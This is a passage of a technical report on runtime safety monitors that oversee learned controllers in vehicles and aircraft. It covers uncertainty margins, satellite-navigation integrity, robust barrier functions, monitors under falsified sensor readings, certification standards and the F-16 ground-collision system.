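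Paudel and Borquez use a statistical margin that changes with the current uncertainty, and their method also predicts how that uncertainty will change. The simulated car gets its position from a beacon, and its position estimate becomes less certain as it drives away. The table compares this method with fixed margins, all set at three standard deviations.

| Margin | Drone runs with a collision | Car runs with a collision | Share of time the car's filter acted |
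|---|---|---|---|
| None (point estimate) | 70.8% | 61.3% | 19% |
| Fixed, for the uncertainty once the estimator has settled | 0.20% | 0.15% | 29% |
| Fixed, for the largest uncertainty considered | 0% | 0% | 49% |
| Adjusted to the current and predicted uncertainty | 0% | 0% | 29% |

A large fixed margin also prevented the collisions, but it made the car's filter intervene much more often. Zero collisions in 2,000 runs is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.19%. In another test, a pursuit with deliberately noisy sensors, the adjusted method had collisions in up to 2.5% of runs and intervened in at least 91%.

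The proof behind this method gives at least a 98.9% probability of being safe at any one moment, not over a whole run. It assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that the estimator reports its uncertainty correctly. If the estimator understated its uncertainty, the margin would be too small.

### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

Aviation has long used error bounds that change while the system is running. A satellite-navigation receiver can calculate a protection level, an upper bound that its position error should exceed only with very small probability. Each operation has an alert limit, the largest position error it can tolerate. The system counts as unavailable when the protection level exceeds the alert limit, according to the European Space Agency (ESA).

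The same scheme would suit the braking vehicle. The 14.5 m trigger distance allows for a distance error of 0.5 m, so the alert limit for distance is 0.5 m. Speed needs its own limit of 0.3 m/s. The table shows the possible cases for distance.

| Actual error (m) | Protection level (m) | Status | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | Available | It drives normally |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | Unavailable | It brakes, although the estimate is good |
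| 0.45 | 0.4 | Misleading information | The trigger distance still covers the error |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | Hazardously misleading information | It may brake too late |

The monitor has no access to the actual error, so it cannot distinguish the last two rows from the first. Definitions of hazardously misleading information also vary. ESA applies the term when the error exceeds the alert limit, whereas a chapter published by the US National Academies applies it to any error greater than the protection level. Anyone comparing two failure rates has to check which definition each one uses.

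In the international requirements that ESA lists, one type of approach with vertical guidance has alert limits of 40 m horizontally and 50 m vertically, and a permitted integrity risk of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per approach, or one in five million. Because the permitted risk is so small, the evidence has to come mainly from analysing what could go wrong.

The National Academies chapter draws lessons from certifying the American system that broadcasts corrections and error bounds for GPS. It calls threat models, which describe the events that could harm a user, the most important requirement and originally the one most lacking. The analysis must also cover every permitted combination of satellites, not only the case where the receiver can use every satellite in view. The designers of the A330's angle-of-attack filter left a comparable gap by not considering frequent spikes.

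Protection levels are usually far larger than the actual errors because, according to GPS World, they have to hold under the worst foreseeable combination of circumstances. This conservatism would cause the vehicle to make more needless stops.

Integrity monitoring also needs a time limit. *Reduction of System Time to Alert on SBAS*, published in Inside GNSS, defines this limit as the longest permitted time between the error exceeding the protection level and the user receiving an alarm. Europe's correction service meets the six-second limit for a common type of precision approach. The example vehicle travels 60 m in six seconds, so it needs a much faster alarm. Even a 0.1 s alarm delay increases the response time to 0.3 s and the trigger distance from 14.5 m to 16.3 m.

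ESA distinguishes accuracy, which describes a system's overall performance, from integrity, which supports a decision about whether to use the system now. An estimator that reports small errors on average is therefore not enough, because the monitor also needs an indication of when the current estimate is unusable. Designers commonly keep the integrity mechanism independent of the parts it checks.

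### Measurement-robust barrier functions

A control barrier function filter can include the error bound in its constraint. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, introduced this method for systems that estimate their state from camera images. With x̂ as the estimate and ε as the largest possible error, the constraint becomes

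∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) + α(h(x̂)) − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ 0.

The first two terms are the ordinary constraint, calculated at the estimate. L₁ bounds how fast the part that does not depend on the command u can change with the state, and L₂ does the same for the part that depends on u. The true state is at most ε away from the estimate, so the value of the ordinary constraint there can be lower by at most ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖). If the inequality holds after subtracting this amount, the ordinary constraint holds at the true state.

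For the vehicle, ignoring delay, let h = d − v²/10 and α(h) = h as before. At an estimated 20 m and 10 m/s, the ordinary filter allows the vehicle to hold its speed. The errors of 0.5 m and 0.3 m/s combine to ε = 0.58, and for speeds up to 20 m/s, L₁ is 5.1 and L₂ is 0.2. The robust filter therefore requires braking at about 1.6 m/s². Checking the worst state directly would require braking at only 0.7 m/s². The robust filter is more cautious because it uses the same L₁ at all speeds, and that value has to be large enough for 20 m/s.

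In exchange, the filter has one constraint instead of infinitely many, and a standard solver can handle it quickly. In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) ran such a filter 250 times a second on a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. They drove it at 1 m/s towards a line 2 m from the origin and allowed for an error of 0.4 m in its camera-based position estimate. With the ordinary filter, the estimated position stayed behind the line but the true position crossed it after 6.7 seconds. With the robust filter, both positions stayed behind it.

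The experiment demonstrates the method on real hardware, but only in one simple scenario. The 0.4 m error limit came from comparing the camera's estimates with more accurate measurements, so it is not guaranteed to hold in every place or lighting condition. Some of the constants came from sampling states in simulation, which could miss the steepest point.

Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025) point out in *Safety Under State Uncertainty* that if the error bound is too large, no measurement-robust function may exist even though an ordinary one does. A designer might then use a smaller bound than the real one, but the method gives no guarantee when the error exceeds that smaller bound. In one of their simulations, the state grew without limit.

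One proposal replaces the error term with a term that depends on how strongly the command affects h. The designer can build this filter without knowing the error bound. The filter keeps the original safe set invariant under small errors and a larger set invariant under moderate ones, so safety declines gradually.

A guarantee for a larger set is useful if the original set includes spare distance, but for the vehicle the larger set may include collision states. The designer still needs the error bound to know which guarantee applies. Such a filter is proven to exist whenever an ordinary one does, but the proof assumes unlimited commands, and real brakes are limited. If the designer makes the new term too strong, the filter becomes needlessly cautious and overreacts to small changes in the estimate.

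### A limit no monitor can avoid

Sometimes the data are too poor for the monitor to decide. Suppose the vehicle is travelling at exactly 10 m/s, and the obstacle is either 14 m away, where holding that speed for another cycle is safe, or 13 m away, where the monitor must brake. Wan and colleagues use three numbers to derive a limit that applies to any monitor in such a situation.

- α is the missed-hazard risk, the highest permitted probability that the monitor admits an unsafe action when the obstacle is at 13 m. It is unrelated to the function α(h) in the barrier constraint.
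- β is the refusal rate, the highest permitted probability that the monitor refuses to hold speed when the obstacle is at 14 m.
- δ measures how well the data distinguish the two cases. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that any given event in the data has in the two cases, so it is 0 if the data look the same and 1 if they always reveal the answer.

The proof has three steps.

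1. At 14 m, the monitor allows the vehicle to hold its speed with a probability of at least 1 − β.
2. The monitor decides from the data alone, so changing the distance to 13 m can lower this probability by at most δ. It is still at least 1 − β − δ.
3. At 13 m, allowing the vehicle to hold its speed is a missed hazard, so this probability can be at most α.

Therefore 1 − β − δ ≤ α, or

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

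Suppose δ = 0.2 and the designer wants the monitor to refuse the safe action no more than 10% of the time, so β = 0.1. Then α is at least 0.7, and the monitor misses the hazard in at least 70% of cases where the obstacle is at 13 m. If the designer instead requires α ≤ 0.001, β must be at least 0.799, and the vehicle brakes needlessly in at least 79.9% of cases where the obstacle is at 14 m. No algorithm that uses the same data can beat these bounds, because the proof covers every such rule.

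Better data can help, but collecting them takes time. For independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ, Wan and colleagues show that n readings of two states a distance D apart give

δ ≤ (√n/2) × (D/σ).

If rain raises σ to 5 m, four readings give a δ of at most 0.2 for distances 1 m apart. Achieving α = 0.001 and β = 0.1 requires a δ of at least 0.899, which takes at least 81 readings. At 20 readings a second, collecting them takes about four seconds, during which the vehicle travels 40 m. If the rain causes the same error in every reading, collecting more does not help.

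The vehicle can still be safe despite this limit. The designer can rule out the dangerous case in advance, for example by keeping obstacles off the route. The monitor can allow only actions that are safe in both cases, such as braking, or hand control to the recovery controller. It cannot reliably permit the faster action while the data are consistent with both cases.

α is also the risk once the vehicle is in the dangerous state. If that state is very rare, the risk per journey may be small even with α = 0.7, and a designer might accept it, but a figure measured with one untrusted controller may not hold for another.

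### When someone falsifies the readings

Engineers can try to measure the rate of random errors, but an attacker can choose the error that does the most harm. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) studies this problem in a mobile phone network where a learned controller shifts traffic between radio cells. A monitor must hand control to a verified controller before a cell becomes overloaded, but many of its measurements come from customers' phones.

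Suppose an attacker can put any values on up to q of the monitor's measurement channels. The system is 2q-sparse observable if the state can still be worked out after removing any 2q channels. Three sensors that measure the same distance meet this condition for q = 1, because removing any two leaves one that still gives the distance. If one sensor is corrupted, the monitor can use the value on which the other two agree.

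Two sensors do not meet the condition, because if they disagree, the monitor cannot tell which one is corrupted. The condition involves 2q channels for the same reason, although the attacker controls only q. The attacker can corrupt half of a group of 2q channels so that the readings would also make sense if the other half were corrupted and the state were safe.

Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, 2q-sparse observability is necessary and sufficient for a monitor that intervenes only when the true state has passed the trigger threshold. The condition is sufficient because it lets the monitor work out the true state. The proof that it is necessary also assumes that the untrusted controller can drive the system into the dangerous state that the false readings hide.

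A monitor that uses the whole set of possible states can stay safe without meeting this condition. With two range sensors, it acts on the shorter reading, so the attacker can cause needless braking but not a collision. In Al-Eryani's simulation, a load deviation of 1 meant overload. A monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred explanation let the deviation reach 52.9, while the monitor that used the whole set kept it below 0.6. But the monitor must keep the set current. When it used the set from the start of its observation period without updating it, the network became overloaded.

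The monitor also does not need the whole state. It needs only enough of it to determine whether the system is on the safe side of the limit, just as the braking check needs distance and speed but not compass heading. Corrupted channels that hide only irrelevant parts of the state do no harm. On the network Al-Eryani studied, the monitor could tolerate one corrupted channel if it had to protect every cell separately, two if only one cell mattered for safety, and three if the limit applied to the total load.

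Channels that the attacker cannot reach help even more. The base stations contain counters that a phone can influence by creating real traffic but cannot falsify. The table shows how many corrupted channels the monitor could tolerate when it had six phone-based channels and had to determine the full state.

| Trusted counters | If any channel may be corrupted | If only phone-based channels may be corrupted |
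|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |

With three trusted counters, the tolerable number rises from two to six. Three are enough to determine the state without the phones, so the monitor can ignore all six phone-based channels. This supports giving a monitor its own sensors, but doing so helps only when the trusted sensors can determine the state by themselves. With two counters, knowing that they are trustworthy does not raise the number.

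These figures come from a noise-free linear model of a single layout, six cells in a ring. Another layout may need a different number of counters or need them in different places. Al-Eryani tested a narrower safety condition on 32 layouts. A limit on total load raised the tolerable number in 78% of them, but never when the cells formed a one-way chain. The analysis also assumes that the attacker controls the same channels throughout.

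With noise, sparse observability alone is not enough. If N is the largest total noise over the observation period, the set of possible states can be up to 2N/γ wide in the quantity that matters for safety, where γ measures how clearly the channels left after removing the worst 2q reveal that quantity. This width must be no larger than the gap between the level up to which the untrusted controller should be free to operate and the trigger threshold. In Al-Eryani's example, γ is 0.913 and the gap is 0.1. The width is 0.066 when N = 0.03, which fits within the gap, but 0.219 when N = 0.1, which does not. In the second case, the monitor would stay safe but sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

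Designers can also overestimate how many corrupted channels a system tolerates. When Al-Eryani fitted a model to simulated data, an error of only 0.14% in the model raised the calculated number from one to three. The fitted model made some hidden states appear slightly observable, although real noise would mask such weak signals. Counting a state as observable only if γ was at least 0.001 returned the calculated number to one.

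## What certifiers ask for and how fielded monitors have performed

Before a monitor goes into service, a regulator or independent assessor must accept the evidence for its check, timing, isolation and sensing. The amount of evidence they expect depends on the harm the monitor is meant to prevent.

### How the hazard sets the level

In aviation, engineers assess the worst effect a failed function could have, and that effect sets the function's development assurance level. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* (Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues) lists the levels as A for catastrophic effects, B for hazardous, C for major and D for minor. The level determines how much checking the developers must do, but it is not a measured failure rate. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, has 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D.

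The hazard determines a monitor's assurance level, however small and simple the monitor is. If a failure of the untrusted controller would call for level A, Nagarajan and colleagues require level A for all the trusted components that bound the controller's behavior. Brat and Pai add that the monitor's level can never be lower than that of the system it observes.

The same braking check may therefore need very different evidence on two aircraft. An air taxi in Europe's strictest category has to meet the same one-in-a-billion target as an airliner. For medium-risk drone operations, Torens and colleagues report a European proposal to require only level C for functions whose failure leads directly to loss of control. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German study in which cargo drones fly over unpopulated land to reduce the risk further, and a monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves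 its permitted area. The low risk rating therefore depends on that monitor working.

Other sectors grade hazards differently.

| Sector and standard | How the hazard sets the requirement | Rule on separating the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation: DO-178C | Worst effect of a failure, levels A to D | Section 2.4.3: the failure that the monitor guards against must not also disable the monitor |
| Nuclear power: IEEE 603 | A system either performs a safety function or does not | Clause 5.6.3: independence from all other systems; clause 6.3: limits on shared sensing |
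| Road vehicles: ISO 26262 | Severity, exposure and controllability, levels A to D, with D the strictest | Part 9, clause 7: analysis of dependent failures; Part 6, Annex D: freedom from interference |
| Machinery: ISO 13849-1 | Severity, frequency and chance of avoiding harm, levels a to e, with e the strictest | Annex F: at least 65 of 100 points for measures against common-cause failure |

IEEE 603 is the strictest about sensors. If one event could both make the ordinary control system create a danger and disable the protection channels meant to respond, clause 6.3 requires protection that the event cannot affect. The example vehicle's design would not meet this requirement, because if its only range sensor stuck at 100 m, the controller would accelerate and the monitor would let it. The design would also violate clause 5.1, which requires the safety system to still work after any single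 failure.

Clause 5 of Part 9 of ISO 26262 lets designers split a safety requirement between two elements. Failing to brake for a pedestrian rates level D because the injury could be fatal, the situation is common and nobody could prevent the collision. Designers can split a level D requirement into B and B, C and A, or D and QM, where QM means ordinary quality management with no added safety requirements. Bringing a neural network even to level B is hard, so the natural choice is D for the monitor and QM for the controller.

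This split is valid only if the two elements are independent. Independence requires freedom from interference, which means that a failure in one element cannot spread to the other. It also requires that the elements have no common cause of failure, such as a shared power supply.

The points system for machinery is easier to audit. Designers score points for measures such as physical separation and diverse technology. But an assessor cannot tell from a score of 65 how often both channels would fail on the same demand.

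### The evidence behind a level

Brat and Pai recommend tracing every requirement to the monitor's code and every part of the code back to a requirement. Torens and colleagues show what this involves for a drone that has to avoid other aircraft. Other aircraft broadcast their positions by radio, but these reports can be wrong or faked, so a monitor compares them with the drone's own measurements.

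One requirement is to repeat this comparison at least every ten seconds. That interval assumes that the drone flies at no more than 200 knots and the other aircraft at no more than 400. At a combined 600 knots, the two aircraft get 1.7 nautical miles closer between checks. A reviewer who can trace the interval to these speeds will notice that faster traffic needs a shorter one.

The monitor is written in RTLola, and the team's compiler places the original equation as a comment above each generated function. In one published example, the comment and the code disagree. With r as the distance in metres, the comment gives the bearing error as

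arctan(370.4/(r − 370.4)),

but the line below it computes

370.4/r − arctan(370.4).

At one nautical mile, or 1,852 m, the first formula gives 0.245 radians, or 14 degrees, which is the limit in the requirement. The second gives −1.37. The printed specification also raises its bearing alarm when the error is within the limit instead of when it exceeds it. Both mistakes may be slips in preparing the paper, but they show that a complete trace does not make the code correct. A proof that the code matches its specification, like those from CopilotVerifier, would catch the formula mistake, but catching the alarm mistake requires checking the specification against the requirement.

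DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use formal proofs in place of some reviews and tests. Brat and Pai want the recovery controller verified from every viable state in which the monitor might switch to it. Section 6.3.4 of DO-178C makes worst-case execution time part of the source-code review.

In fault injection, engineers deliberately corrupt readings, stop programs or delay messages to test whether the trusted parts respond as the analysis predicts. For example, they might freeze the range reading at 20 m while the vehicle drives at a steady 10 m/s. The real distance falls to the 13.3 m trigger distance in 0.67 s, so the input manager must detect the frozen reading within that time. ISO 26262 recommends fault injection most strongly at its higher levels.

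Common-cause analysis identifies events that could make the monitor and the controller fail together. The aviation guideline ARP4761 divides it into three studies, which cover equipment installed close together, outside events such as fire or a bird strike, and shared design errors. The flawed specification behind both software versions on the A330 near Learmonth is an example of a shared design error.

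The monitor can also create hazards, for example by braking in fast traffic, so Brat and Pai include its failures in the safety analysis of the whole system. They accept that a monitor guarding against a more serious hazard may be allowed more false alarms.

### Whether a monitor relieves the controller of its duties

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the current edition of F3269, offers runtime assurance as an "alternative to design-time assurance" for the untrusted controller. Developers cannot produce the usual evidence for some controllers, because the algorithms are too complex or the manufacturer does not release the source code. Automotive parts may lack the documents that aviation requires despite a long service history. ASTM also wants developers to be able to improve the controller after certification with little repeat work.

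Nagarajan and colleagues explain that traditional certification assumes each piece of hardware and software contributes independently to safety, so each needs its own assurance. If trusted components can contain anything the controller does, there is less reason to demand the same evidence for the controller. They also argue that the cost of traditional certification keeps some equipment that would improve safety out of light aircraft.

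Brat and Pai do not accept this relief. Developers have to show that the whole system is safe, and the controller and the monitor may interact in unforeseen ways. Assuring the controller is a second defence against such interactions. They also point out that the ASTM standard itself warns designers not to use a monitor to make up for a poor controller. They argue that without assurance objectives, nobody has a basis for deciding whether the controller is poor.

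The earlier formula for the missed-hazard rate supports them. Suppose the target is 10⁻⁹ per hour and the monitor has a 10⁻⁴ probability of containing a relevant fault. Ignoring shared parts, the controller must then fail dangerously no more than once in 100,000 hours to meet the target. An unassessed controller might fail dangerously every ten hours, which would make the bound 10⁻⁵ per hour, 10,000 times the target.

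But the usual duties may achieve little for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, note that software testers normally measure coverage, the share of a program that their tests have exercised. Every input exercises all the neurons in a network to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

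Older aviation standards already let a monitor lower the level required of the function it supervises. Under section 2.4.3 of DO-178C, a suitable monitor can reduce that function's software level to the one that fits a simple loss of the function. For example, an autopilot that suddenly commands a dive near the ground could be catastrophic, while one that disconnects may only give the pilot more work. If the monitor reliably disconnects the autopilot before such a dive, the autopilot needs only the lower level. ARP4754A, the guideline for aircraft systems, limits how far the level can drop when two independent functions together guard against a catastrophe. If one is at level A, the other may be no lower than level C.

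This seems more defensible than either full relief or none, because the relief depends on what the monitor prevents. It gives less relief than the D and QM split for road vehicles. Torens and colleagues similarly hold that a monitor can reduce the controller's level but must itself meet the highest level the function requires. Developers can also get credit for partial evidence. Nagarajan and colleagues cite a 2016 study of autopilots for light aircraft, which found that certifiers need not treat the controller as a complete black box.

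### Rules for learned components in December 2026

If a learned controller keeps some duties, certifiers need to define them. The main attempt to do so in aviation is a joint standard from SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with publication planned for 31 December 2026. A committee presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave the previous target as June 2026. A first ballot had drawn about 1,800 comments.

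According to the presentation, the first issue covers only models trained offline on labelled examples, and only level C or below. It therefore leaves out reinforcement learning, which was used to train the neural network on the delivery robot. EUROCAE plans a report on that gap for June 2027.

In principle, a learned controller at level C behind an independent monitor at level A would satisfy both the level C limit and the older floor. Applicants still have to persuade the regulator. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that neither the American nor the European regulator lowers a network's level merely because it is one component of a larger system. An independent monitor is a stronger argument for a lower level, but applicants have to make that argument for each design.

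The European regulator, EASA, is writing general rules first. None of the following documents is yet a final rule.

| EASA document | Status | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 | Assistance to people and human-AI teams; models frozen at approval; no reinforcement learning |
| Concept paper, Issue 03 | Proposed; comments closed on 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation |
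| First rule proposal | Opened for comment in November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act |
| Second rule proposal | Planned for 2026 | Applies the general framework to each area of aviation |

EASA describes the objectives in Issue 02 as a first set, not as definitive means of compliance. The proposed Issue 03 also covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent (EASA, 2026). EASA says the first rule proposal is meant to prepare for AI in more areas of aviation. In *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, Bailey (2025) reports the plan for the second proposal.

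The FAA, the American regulator, works from individual applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the company deliberately chose a level D function, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. The FAA agreed on how Collins could show compliance and recorded this in an approved issue paper, a document that settles a question the existing rules don't cover.

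The FAA also has doubts about the joint standard because the standard concentrates on how developers build a model. The agency wants more evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error, its sensitivity to small input changes and how completely the data cover the permitted inputs. For a controller behind a monitor, such figures would help estimate how often the monitor has to act.

Outside aviation, ISO and IEC published a technical report on functional safety and AI, ISO/IEC TR 5469, in 2024. It describes ways to use AI in or alongside safety functions, including having a conventional component supervise the AI, but contains no requirements to certify against. The committees then began work on a successor with requirements, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Carmakers have had a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, since the end of 2024.

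### The F-16's ground-collision system

The best-known monitor in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16. The ASTM standard grew partly out of it. Hook and Skoog report in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* that a working group formed to turn the approach into a standard after the FAA heard how NASA researchers had extended the system to other aircraft and hazards.

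They describe a cycle with these steps:

1. The system measures the aircraft's own motion and scans the stored terrain around its path.
2. It reduces the terrain to a simpler profile and adds a margin for uncertainty.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover.
4. It compares that path with the profile and calculates how much time is left.
5. When the time runs out and its integrity checks pass, it commands the recovery and records the event.

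The F-16 recovers by rolling upright and pulling up at about 5 g. If it is diving at 30 degrees and 250 m/s with its wings already level, it loses about 210 m of height during a 5 g pull-up. It is descending at 125 m/s, so it loses up to another 125 m for every second spent rolling or waiting for the controls to respond.

These figures show why false alarms were a difficult design problem. A recovery could start up to 1.5 seconds early without counting as a nuisance, and in this dive the aircraft descends about 190 m in that time. If the terrain data or the measured height could be wrong by 50 m, allowing for that error alone would use up 0.4 of the 1.5 seconds.

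The US Air Force fitted the system to its F-16s in 2014 and 2015, and the F-35 received a version in late 2019. Around 2020, Hook and Skoog credited it with saving nine lives. This is strong evidence that a monitor can work in service, because each case involved a real aircraft heading for the ground. The figure counts people, so saving one two-seat aircraft may add two to the total.

The count is not enough to calculate a success rate, because it is reported without the number of activations, false pull-ups or crashes that the system failed to prevent. The system's known limits are the excluded flight phases and its dependence on a working navigation unit.

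The system also supervises trained pilots, who seldom fly towards the ground by mistake. Suppose it fails on one activation in 100. If pilots need it once in 100,000 hours, missed recoveries cause one crash in ten million hours. A learned controller that needed it once in 100 hours would crash once in 10,000 hours with the same monitor.

### Learned controllers in flight

Learned controllers have flown for many years, usually with a person as the last safeguard. Nagarajan and colleagues describe an experimental aircraft that flew over two decades with a neural network that learned how the real aircraft differed from its model. A safety pilot took over when it behaved badly. The ASTM standard allows a person in this role.

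DARPA and the US Air Force let learned controllers fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, on 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Some of these flights included mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots were on board and did not have to take over during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the programme, so the flights were not 21 trials of the same controller. They do show that engineers can test learned controllers at high speed close to another aircraft, and revise them quickly, without an accident.

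Hook and Skoog planned to test several monitors together on a 115-pound drone, again with a safety pilot. Separate monitors cover terrain, other aircraft, airspace boundaries and forced landings. If their responses conflict, a component called the moral compass selects the action that avoids the worst consequence. Hook and Skoog argue that several simple monitors are easier to verify than one large one, although the priority rules then need verification too.

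### What flight records can show about rare failures

If a system has no failures on n independent occasions, the 95% upper bound on its failure probability is about 3/n when n is large. The table applies this kind of calculation to several records. The first two rows assume no failures, which the published figures do not establish.

| Record | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 9 activations, all successful | Fails on 28% of activations |
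| 21 flights, no takeover needed | Needs a takeover on 13% of flights |
| 2,995 activations, all successful | Fails on 0.1% of activations |
| 28 million flight hours with one upset, as for the A330 and A340 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| 3 billion flight hours, no failure | 10⁻⁹ per hour |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 250 hours a year would need 12,000 years to fly the hours in the last row. Even the A330 and A340 record is more than a hundred times too weak to support a claim of 10⁻⁹. These bounds also assume that conditions stay the same. A new version of the monitor or controller, a different route or a new kind of sensor makes past flights less reliable evidence about future ones.

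Records give much better estimates of false alarm rates, because false alarms are more common. Ten false alarms in 1,000 hours put the true rate between about 5 and 18 per 1,000 hours. Engineers can collect this evidence before the monitor has any authority by running it alongside the controller and recording when it would have acted.

They can also learn more from each successful activation by recording how close it came to failing. If the example vehicle always stops at least 2 m from the obstacle, its delay and braking assumptions are probably sound. If it often stops within 10 cm, something in the calculation is too optimistic, even if the vehicle has never collided. Brat and Pai recommend keeping such data so that engineers can look for early signs of trouble. A shrinking margin can reveal a wrong assumption long before the first accident, but only for the kinds of situation the vehicle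 has already met.
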